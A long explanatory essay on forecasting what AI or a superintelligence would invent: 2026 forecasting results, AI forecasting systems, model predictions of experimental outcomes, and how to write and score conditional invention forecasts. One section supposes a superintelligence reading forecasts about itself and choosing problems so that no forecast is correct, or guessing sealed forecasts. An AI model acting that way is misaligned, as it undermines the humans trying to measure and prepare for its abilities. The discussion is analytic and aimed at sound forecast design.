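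AI could improve faster than forecasters expected, even on a measure with a clear trend. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

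People who put less weight on base rates also made mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who did very well in the 2025 survey of AI forecasts, predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that within months this prediction seemed clearly wrong, but that it turned out to be more ambiguous when she checked.

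Reliance on base rates explains the errors in the mathematics forecasts better than a single unlucky mistake does. Forecasters kept starting from the record of human mathematicians, when what mattered was how fast AI systems were improving. But this evidence comes from one subject over a few years, and a forecaster who reacted by expecting every technology to arrive early would have done badly on carbon capture.

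### What mathematics leaves out

Mathematics is an unusually easy subject for forecasters because the Clay Institute had already published an official description of each Millennium problem, so nobody had to work out what AI might discover. People who forecast a superintelligence's inventions have to work that out themselves. AI's record on setting its own targets is also less clear. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Zvi quotes, wrote after the October release that nobody could yet show AI was better than people at proposing conjectures.

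The work also needed no physical experiments, whereas a new drug needs years of testing. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, decided to try all of the open ones, and announced its Navier–Stokes proof a week later. Writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours.

Bridson expects the effects to spread beyond mathematics. He compared mathematics to the canary in the coal mine and said that scientific breakthroughs researchers thought were decades away could come much sooner, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* The events of 2026 support him for the parts of science that consist of thinking, but they don't show how much a better thinker could shorten the rest.

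These forecasts could also come true without anyone building or using anything. The new method for multiplying matrices isn't practical so far. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. A forecast that AI would give engineers better models of turbulence in 2026 would not have come true yet.

The rumours also matter for predicting dates. OpenAI's model could apparently solve Navier–Stokes before anyone asked it to, and the company started when it did because it thought competitors were ahead. Forecasters who knew exactly how capable the model was would still have had to guess when someone would try it on the problem.

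Finally, these forecasts combined uncertainty about how fast AI would improve with uncertainty about how hard the problems were. A forecaster who gave AI a 5% chance in 2026 may have doubted that AI would improve so quickly, or may have expected it to but thought the problems would still be too hard. A forecast conditional on superintelligence assumes that improvement, so an error about the speed of AI progress would affect it much less. Mayland's 80% for 2040 rested largely on his belief that extremely powerful AI would probably exist by then, and he might have gone higher if FRI had told him to assume it. None of the questions included that assumption, so the forecasters' scores don't show how well people can predict what an AI of known ability would discover.

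## Do AI forecasters do better than people at this?

In 2026, the best AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that they can predict a superintelligence's inventions. Forecasts of those inventions usually cover longer periods, depend on superintelligence arriving first, and may concern things nobody has described yet.

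### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models, such as Claude or GPT, inside a program that guides them through research. One of the best systems, from the company Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves documents, and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make their own estimates, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

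Many developers then adjust the result, which helps if a system is consistently too cautious or too confident. A common method, Platt scaling, uses the log-odds of a probability p, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The developer chooses the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on past questions. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, reports that this method improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

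Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three could still be wrong. The explanation from FutureSearch's system described halving colds in 14 years as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its 7% isn't a forecast of what a superintelligence could do about colds.

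### Where they stand in late 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. AIs also took second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However, the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

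FRI compares AI with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead. In July 2026, FRI announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would still produce, about 41% of the time, a gap as large as the one FRI found.

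This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a small real difference could go undetected. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so FRI had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to ask them for new forecasts in autumn 2026.

Metaculus ran a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AIs couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The AI team's average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero would be a tie. It had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the AI team had nearly caught up, though only on questions about the next few months. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI.

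### Do they copy market prices?

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench can show forecasters the current market price, which is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the leading systems might be repackaging these prices instead of making their own forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes FRI's figures for an older model, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

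In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after allowing for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The table shows some scores for market questions on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50.

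| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price they saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the prices didn't give AI an unfair advantage. FRI had already disclosed how much the prices help, and it publishes a separate ranking of models that don't see them. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters can reach the same number independently.

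Nobody runs a busy market on what a superintelligence would build in its first two years, so an AI forecaster would have no price to start from. Without a price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than answering 50% every time. But they also lacked the news searches and combined estimates that the best systems use, so those systems would probably do better.

### Conditional and long-range questions

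A forecast of what a superintelligence would invent is a conditional forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI found around November 2025 that AIs were significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand the concept. FRI's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but they are working on a better test.

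They also said that telling an AI to adopt the views of people who expect very fast AI progress doesn't help, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out the consequences. A forecaster that did this for inventions might raise its estimates for a new proof and a new Alzheimer's drug by the same amount, even though a superintelligence would still have to wait for the drug's trials.

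FRI is testing AI's conditional forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, play it forward many times and compare the results with an AI's forecast. This could show whether an AI can accurately forecast the effects of a change. But the game's inventions come from a fixed list, so the test can't show whether an AI could predict an invention no one has thought of yet.

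There is hardly any evidence on how well AI forecasts events many years ahead. The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts four months ahead, and good AI forecasters are too new to have a longer record. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in longer-range forecasts. Researchers may be able to avoid waiting years for results by testing models trained only on old text.

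Better forecasters may also improve on current predictions by less than people expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that when a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would have given it 54% to 62% on average. The estimate comes from rough comparisons with past advances and mostly concerns world politics, where chance plays a large part. Whether a molecular factory could work doesn't depend on chance, so a forecaster who understood chemistry much better than people do could in principle be far more certain of the answer.

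### Claude's forecast of the Riemann proof

Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, which was a particularly bad forecast. It had also rated any probability above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The forecast's logarithmic score is −ln 0.0005, or about 7.6, twice as bad as the superforecasters' 3.77 for Olympiad gold.

Claude later identified several errors. The largest was that it hadn't considered why someone was asking. People are more likely to ask about a proof in the next few weeks if they have heard that one may already exist. Suppose that the question is 100 times more likely when a proof is about to appear than when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability should then rise from 0.05% to:

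(0.0005 × 100) / (0.0005 × 100 + 0.9995) ≈ 4.8%

A single forecast can't show how well calibrated Claude is in general. But a Claude model helped find this proof, so an AI's ability to make a discovery doesn't guarantee that it can predict it.

### Predicting results before publication

Some researchers have tested whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 405 questions based on physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models read a description of each experiment and predicted its result without searching the web.

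The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human specialists answered about 20% correctly. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10–13%.

The specialists were much better than the models at knowing which of their own answers to trust. They got about 5% right when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was very predictable. The models got about 20% right however predictable they considered the result. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on a specialist's advice, but it wouldn't know which of a model's predictions to trust. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer the best available.

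*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on experiments that nobody had run before. AI models proposed 288 changes to machine learning programs, half meant to improve a program's score and half to worsen it. The researchers then ran the experiments and compared the results with five models' predictions, but they didn't test any people.

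The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted in 82% of cases whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea it ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because predictions such as Opus 5.5's rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But any unsure forecaster should make predictions that are less extreme than the results. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change, the actual change was on average about 80% as large (0.49 / 0.61), so by that measure its predictions were slightly too bold.

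### Choosing an answer and thinking of one

In all these experiments, somebody had already described what the researchers would do. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, also tested whether models could come up with the approach themselves. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and turned them into several kinds of question. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on advances that came after its training data ended.

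| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the successful approach from four options | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose an approach | 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one | No simple equivalent |
| Say whether a described advance will happen by a date | 49% correct | 57% by always answering "no" |

One question was how to make opioid painkillers work better without further slowing the patient's breathing. The answer was a drug that makes the opioid receptor favour releasing a certain molecule over binding it. GPT-5.4 was given four options, including the right one, and chose a different one. When Wu and colleagues described the result and asked for its date, the model answered November 2029, almost four years after the actual date.

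Every model's predicted dates were too late on average, partly because the study covers only events that had happened, which leaves out many predictions that were too early. Mullins's comparison of early and late forecasts has the same limitation.

The first two rows of the table aren't directly comparable because choosing and proposing are scored differently. Sehwag and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the models did worse without them, although the experiments were the same.

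A list of options makes the task easier because whoever wrote it has already discarded nearly all the wrong answers and kept the right one. Choosing correctly from four equally likely options takes two bits of information (log₂ 4). If there were a million equally likely designs, naming the right one without a list would take about 20 bits, so the list provides the other 18.

Wu and colleagues could write such a list because they knew which approach had succeeded. Nobody can write one for an invention that hasn't been described, for the same reason that MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster couldn't predict the wheel. A forecaster can list known proposals and add "something else", but if "something else" is given a 60% probability, the forecast doesn't help anyone prepare for a particular device.

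Forecasters who name their own ideas are also harder to score. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the papers on a topic up to a certain date. Each model named up to five ideas it expected researchers to pursue next, and another model compared them with later papers. The small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader. A broad idea matches more papers, just as a vague prediction from the 1960s fits more later events. Li, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

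A choice between two ideas is simpler to score. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model learned to predict which of two ideas would do better on a test. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AI forecasters are therefore likely to be more useful for comparing inventions that people have already proposed, such as Drexler's factories or Freitas's probe, than for naming new ones. They might also do well with function forecasts, since people can list many things they want a technology to do.

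### Could each AI generation forecast the next?

Each generation of AI is closer in ability to the next than people are to a superintelligence. So perhaps today's AI could predict what its successor will invent, that successor could predict what the next one will invent, and so on up to superintelligence.

This argument assumes that each gap in ability is small enough, that forecasting ability grows along with inventive ability, and that someone can pass the forecasts along the chain. The 2026 evidence casts doubt on the first two assumptions. Claude gave a 0.05% chance to a proof that a Claude model helped to produce, even though there was little or no gap in ability between them. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested predicted the results of ideas from models of about the same generation. Even the best of them accounted for only half of the variation in results, although they could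 read each idea first, which nobody could do with the ideas of a future AI.

The third assumption is a problem because the later forecasters don't exist yet. To get the whole chain of forecasts now, today's AI would have to predict what its successor would predict about the next generation. Today's AI would be doing all the forecasting, so the chain would add no new knowledge. This is close to Popper's point that nobody can know now what will only be discovered later.

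Errors would also build up. Suppose each generation estimates how much faster the next one will do research, and is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows the typical error after several steps.

| Steps | If errors are equally likely to be too high or too low | If errors are always in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.0-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 5 | 2.5-fold | 7.6-fold |

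Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so the last column may be closer to reality. Information about particular inventions could be lost even faster. If each step kept 49% of the variation, as Opus 5.5's predictions did, and the errors were unrelated, about 12% would remain after three steps and 3% after five.

People could avoid most of this by waiting for each generation to arrive before asking it to predict what the next will invent. Each AI would then start from what its predecessors had actually invented, and people could check the earlier forecasts before trusting new ones. But the forecast of a superintelligence's inventions would come only from the generation just before it. If new generations arrived every six months, governments would have about six months to prepare.

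## How should such a forecast be written and scored?

People can learn which forecasters, human or AI, to trust only if someone can later settle whether their forecasts came true. The forecast "superintelligence will cure ageing" is too vague to settle. Two people could watch the same events for 20 years and still disagree about whether the AI was a superintelligence, whether its treatment was a cure and whether it came soon enough.

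Good forecasting questions need long criteria, which typically run to several hundred words per question in one set from FutureSearch. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote 14,073 questions, of which only 1,499 passed checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication. It estimates that about 4% of those 1,499 still needed to be cancelled because nobody could settle them properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The questions covered only about the next three months.

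### Turning a slogan into a question

#### What starts the clock

The period covered by a forecast about the two years after AGI may have started in September 2026 or may not have started yet, because there is no agreed definition of AGI. That month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" as the company introduced its GPT-6 Astra model. Days later, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Hornet's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman admitted AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) lists four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, the range of mental abilities and the ability to speed up research.

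"Superintelligence" has the same problem, so the question should replace the word with something people can observe. For example, the forecast period could begin when an AI beats teams of leading specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields, on month-long research projects chosen by people outside the AI companies.

The question should also include the definition in full, in case somebody changes it later. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about taxi trips in "Level 4" self-driving cars, Mayland first checked whether the organisation that defines Level 4 was likely to revise the definition.

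People may still dispute the date. One remedy is to score the forecast twice, from the earliest and the latest date that a substantial share of specialists accept. Suppose these are March 2031 and March 2033. A ten-year forecast gets the same result from both unless the invention arrives between March 2041 and March 2043. The result of a two-year forecast like Cotra's depends much more on which date is used, because its two periods don't overlap.

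Another remedy is to ask a second question with a calendar deadline, such as the end of 2045, so that nobody has to recognise a superintelligence to score it. Huxiu reports that OpenAI made a similar change to a contract, replacing a clause that depended on the arrival of AGI with a fixed term.

#### What the treatment must do

A "cure for ageing" could mean slowing it, stopping it or reversing it, so the question should state what the invention must do, include a number, and leave the design open.

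In 2001, a panel of heart disease experts gave a 100% chance that within 20 years, magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual way of imaging the heart's arteries, which involves inserting a tube. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked specialists to check the panel's forecasts. Some hospitals had begun to replace the tube, but with a different kind of scan, so the forecast was partly right about the function and wrong about the design.

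Death rates are a suitable measure for ageing. An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk would give a 70-year-old the risk of a 62-year-old. Cutting it to a sixteenth would give them the risk of a 38-year-old. A forecaster might give a 40% probability to a halving, 15% to a reduction to a quarter and 3% to a reduction to a sixteenth. These three numbers are more informative than a single probability of a "cure".

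Comparing death rates also gives an answer sooner than comparing lifespans. Suppose 10,000 people in their early seventies join a trial, half of them get the treatment, and 2.5% of the untreated people die each year. After three years, about 366 untreated people will have died. If the treatment halves the death rate, only about 185 treated people will have died, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But this test would miss a treatment that works only if people start it young.

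#### The deadline and the evidence

The forecast question needs one deadline for the invention and a later one for the evidence. If both had to arrive within ten years, a treatment that doctors first used in year eight would not count, because its three-year trial would still be running. The forecast would then depend partly on how quickly trials finish.

A forecast should also say which evidence counts and what judges should use if that evidence isn't available. In a random sample of 100 questions from Bosse and colleagues' set, three had to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two never published the required figures. This risk is greater for long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. Researchers who checked it found two sources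 that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

#### The judge

A forecast question should name the people who will decide the outcome, because cases will arise that the writer of even a detailed question didn't foresee. These judges should have no stake in the result and shouldn't know what probabilities the forecasters gave. Shekelle and Goldman deliberately included some members of the original panels among their judges, who gave the forecasts overall grades of B+ for Alzheimer's disease and B for heart disease. Those grades may have been generous, because some of the judges had helped make the forecasts.

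Judging forecasts also costs money, which somebody should set aside at the start. The 2001 project also included forecasts about cancer and the biology of ageing, but Shekelle and Goldman didn't have the resources to check them.

#### If superintelligence never arrives

If the condition isn't met, nobody should get a score for the question. Counting it as a "no" would penalize someone who gave the treatment a 70% chance if superintelligence arrived, but didn't expect it to arrive. The question also needs a deadline for the condition, or it could stay open forever.

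Under this rule, forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that will probably be void. The companion question with a calendar deadline partly solves this problem, because it always gets an answer.

#### The finished question

The slogan could become:

> Suppose that before 2050 an AI beats teams of leading specialists at month-long research projects in at least 18 of 20 fields, under the attached rules. Within ten years of the date this happens, will doctors have begun to use a treatment that at least halves the death rate of people aged 70 to 74? The answer is "yes" if doctors begin using such a treatment in that time and, within 15 years of the same date, a randomised trial with at least 10,000 participants shows that it has this effect. Otherwise, the answer is "no". Five named judges will decide by majority, using the published trial and national death records, or an independent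 audit of the participants if those records are unavailable. If no AI meets the condition before 2050, the question is void.

The attached rules would list the fields and explain how to choose the projects and specialists. The question leaves out who invents the treatment. If the inventor matters, that needs a separate question, because people and AI may have worked on the treatment together.

### Scoring a list of inventions

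Suppose a forecaster makes a list of five technologies. All the probabilities and outcomes in this table are invented.

| Technology | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels at half today's price | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| A malaria vaccine that works for life | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| A treatment that halves death rates at 70 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| A battery that stores five times as much energy per kilogram | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
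| A probe launched at half the speed of light | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.85, so the Brier score is 0.85 / 5, or 0.17. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

But five outcomes are too few to show much skill. If solar panels had not reached half price, the first error would have been 0.81 and the score 0.33, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%.

The score also depends on which technologies are on the list. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forecaster who always gives probability b to events that happen with frequency b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only about 0.01 for events that happen 1% of the time. If the forecaster added five nearly impossible devices to the list, gave each a 1% chance and none appeared, the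 score would fall from 0.17 to about 0.085. Brier scores can therefore be compared fairly only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Verbal grades can also fail to separate better forecasts from worse ones. The 2001 panel gave five advances against Alzheimer's disease a 30% or 40% chance of widespread use by 2021. The later judges thought none would be in widespread use by then, but they rated four of the forecasts "close to correct" and one "directionally correct", because the panel had considered all five unlikely. If none were, the panel's Brier score was 0.13. Someone who gave each advance 10% would have scored 0.01, and could have received the same grades under the judges' criteria.

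### Counting what the list missed

The score of 0.17 covers only the five technologies that the forecaster thought of. Suppose that judges later name the 20 most important inventions of the period, and that three of them were on the list. The list's coverage is then:

3 / 20 = 15%

Scorers should report accuracy and coverage separately, because a forecaster can easily improve one while making the other worse. A list of near-certainties would have an excellent Brier score but might cover nothing important. Scorers should also report the length of the list, because a list of 1,000 devices might cover most of the 20, but nobody could prepare for all 1,000.

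Few studies allow us to calculate both the share of forecasts that succeeded and the share of successful technologies that were forecast. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), the economist Jeffrey Funk checked 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. He found seven of them, such as "enviromatics", too vague to assess. Only four of the other 33, or 12%, had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015. Funk also found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion but weren't on the magazine's lists, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. The magazine had therefore chosen four of the 12 successful technologies he identified, or 33%. The true figure may be lower, because Funk didn't try to find every successful technology that the magazine missed.

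Coverage depends heavily on how the judges choose the important inventions. Shekelle and Goldman's heart specialists proposed 11 innovations that the 2001 panel might have missed, but only two got the required two-thirds of the votes. Drug-coated stents and a new class of blood thinners were among those that came closest, so a lower threshold might have doubled the number of misses. The organisers should set the voting rule in advance, and the judges should name the inventions before they see anyone's list. An invention should count as covered only if it meets the criteria of a question on the list. Otherwise, a vague entry such as "a new medicine" could be credited with covering many unrelated inventions.

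Forecasters should also estimate what share of the important inventions their list will miss. If the forecaster in the example had said 60%, when the true share was 85%, they would have overestimated how much they could foresee by 25 percentage points. The estimate would also be useful long before anyone could score it. A government that expects its forecasters to miss 85% of the important inventions should spend less on preparing for particular devices and more on things that would help with almost any invention, such as emergency services and the ability to change laws quickly.

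### Why 20 forecasts may count as two

A list of 20 predicted inventions may provide fewer than 20 independent tests of a forecaster, because the outcomes could share a few causes. If a superintelligence learns to simulate human cells, it could produce a malaria vaccine, a cancer drug and a treatment for ageing within months of each other. All three may fail if governments stop it from running laboratories.

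Let n be the number of forecasts and r the average correlation between their scores. The average of n scores then varies by chance as much as the average of this many independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 forecasts and r = 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

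Longer lists help very little when the correlation is high. At r = 0.5, the effective number of independent predictions can never exceed two. People who test language models face a similar problem when questions come in groups, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for it.

Correlated outcomes also reward gambling. Suppose all 20 inventions depend on whether the AI can simulate cells, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster gives each invention 50% and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler who gives each one 100% scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's expected score of 0.5 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

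Their remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single hidden event decides everything. This won't work for superintelligence, which will arrive only once, if at all. For the same reason, nobody can measure r from the outcomes.

There are partial remedies. The list can cover subjects with different bottlenecks, such as mathematics, batteries and medicine. Forecasters can also give separate probabilities for the case where the AI can simulate cells and the case where it can't. And they can state how likely two inventions are to arrive together, which reveals the correlation they expect between the outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of two inventions 50% and both together 37.5%, that correlation is:

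(0.375 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

### Secret, forbidden and unwanted inventions

A superintelligence might be able to make something that never appears in public. The finished question about ageing covers only whether doctors used a treatment, so forecasters who care whether the AI could have produced one need a second question that begins with "could".

| What happened | "Did it appear in public?" | "Could the AI have made it?" |
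|---|---|---|
| Someone built it in secret | No, until somebody reveals it | Yes, but the judges don't know |
| The law forbade it | No | Unknown without a test |
| Nobody wanted it | No | Unknown without a test |

Secrecy can make a correct forecast look wrong. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and announced the weapon's existence on 6 August. If a question had asked whether anyone would build such a bomb by 31 July, a judge with only public evidence would have answered "no". The question could instead ask whether the invention will be publicly known by the deadline, which a judge can settle. But forecasters would then have to predict both the invention and whether its makers would reveal it, much as the Millennium question combined solving a problem with getting the solution confirmed. Judges could also reopen old questions when governments release their records,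 but that may take decades, and nobody knows a good way to score forecasts of inventions that stay secret.

If an invention is forbidden or unwanted, specialists can examine the AI's design for it or ask the AI to build a small, harmless version. Testing every design would be expensive, but testing a few at random may be enough. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar plan for forecasting whether other researchers could reproduce the results of published studies. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and researchers would multiply the payments for the chosen studies by 20. Forecasters don't know which studies will be chosen, so they have a reason to forecast all of them honestly. Engineers could choose which unbuilt designs to test in the same way.

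This doesn't work for dangerous inventions. Nobody should build a new biological weapon to score a forecast, and even sharing a detailed design with judges would be dangerous.

### When the inventor reads the forecast

A superintelligence could read the forecasts about itself and act on them. Suppose it solves every problem that forecasters give less than a 50% chance of being solved, and ignores the rest, which nobody else solves. A forecast of 20% would then be too low, a forecast of 80% would be too high, and no other probability would be correct either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a forecast of many COVID-19 infections leads governments to prevent them.

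A forecast can also help make itself true. Suppose an optimistic forecast attracts money, so that a stated probability F leads to a real probability of 0.2 + 0.6F. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without a forecast, the chance might have been 20%.

Boeken and colleagues propose to fix this by making the forecast conditional on the response. Forecasters would answer two questions: whether the AI will solve the problem if it works on it, and whether anyone will solve it if the AI doesn't. In the first example, the answers are 100% and 0%, and they stay correct whatever the AI reads. This works only if the forecast affects the result solely through the AI's decision about whether to work on the problem.

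Ordinary scores can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the AI will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and only the forecast for the chosen project gets a score. The first project has a 60% chance of success and the second has 5%. An honest forecaster steers the AI to the first project and can expect a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A forecaster who falsely gives the first project 0% but honestly gives the second 5% steers the AI to the second and can expect 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Lower Brier scores are better, so the dishonest forecaster gets a much better score by steering the AI to the project that is less likely to succeed.

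One remedy is to reward forecasters partly for how well the chosen project turns out. Boeken and colleagues show that this can make honest forecasting the best strategy. Another remedy is to seal the forecasts until the deadline, but then nobody can use them to prepare. A superintelligence might also guess what the sealed forecasts contain, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

### Why a condition isn't a cause

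Suppose forecasters give a treatment for ageing a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That 30-percentage-point difference can appear even when superintelligence adds nothing to the chance of a treatment, as in this invented example.

| Research funding | Chance of this funding | Chance of superintelligence | Chance of the treatment, with or without superintelligence |
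|---|---|---|---|
| Booms | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Slumps | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If superintelligence arrives, there is an 80% chance that funding has boomed, so the chance of the treatment is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. The chance is higher with superintelligence only because its arrival is a sign that funding was high.

Causation can also run in the opposite direction. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If rising emissions make people demand the treaty, emissions will be more likely to rise in cases where governments sign it.

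Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A government that wants to prepare for superintelligence needs to know what will exist if it arrives, so the ordinary conditional probability of 50% is the right number. That number could badly mislead a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence, because that government needs to know what difference a ban would make.

One remedy is to ask about each level of funding separately. In the example, forecasters would give the treatment 60% in a boom whether or not superintelligence arrives, which shows that superintelligence has no effect. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could do this for every combination of ten yes-or-no factors, 1,024 in all. But this works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

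Randomising the decision would deal with the other causes too. Nobody will decide at random whether superintelligence should exist, but a government could draw lots to decide which laboratories get a new AI first.

Forecasters can also practise on simulations. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) point out in *ForecastBench-Sim* that real-world tests can't normally score a causal forecast, because only one history happens. In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can get around this by replaying a saved game with one thing changed, such as a civilisation's form of government. But Lee and colleagues warn that skill at the game may not carry over to the real world.

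#### Conditions that depend on later news

Suppose the question is, "If regulators approve the AI's treatment, will it work?" Regulators approve treatments that do well in trials, so in most cases where the treatment fails, they won't approve it and the question will be void. Forecasters should therefore give a high probability even if they expect the treatment to fail.

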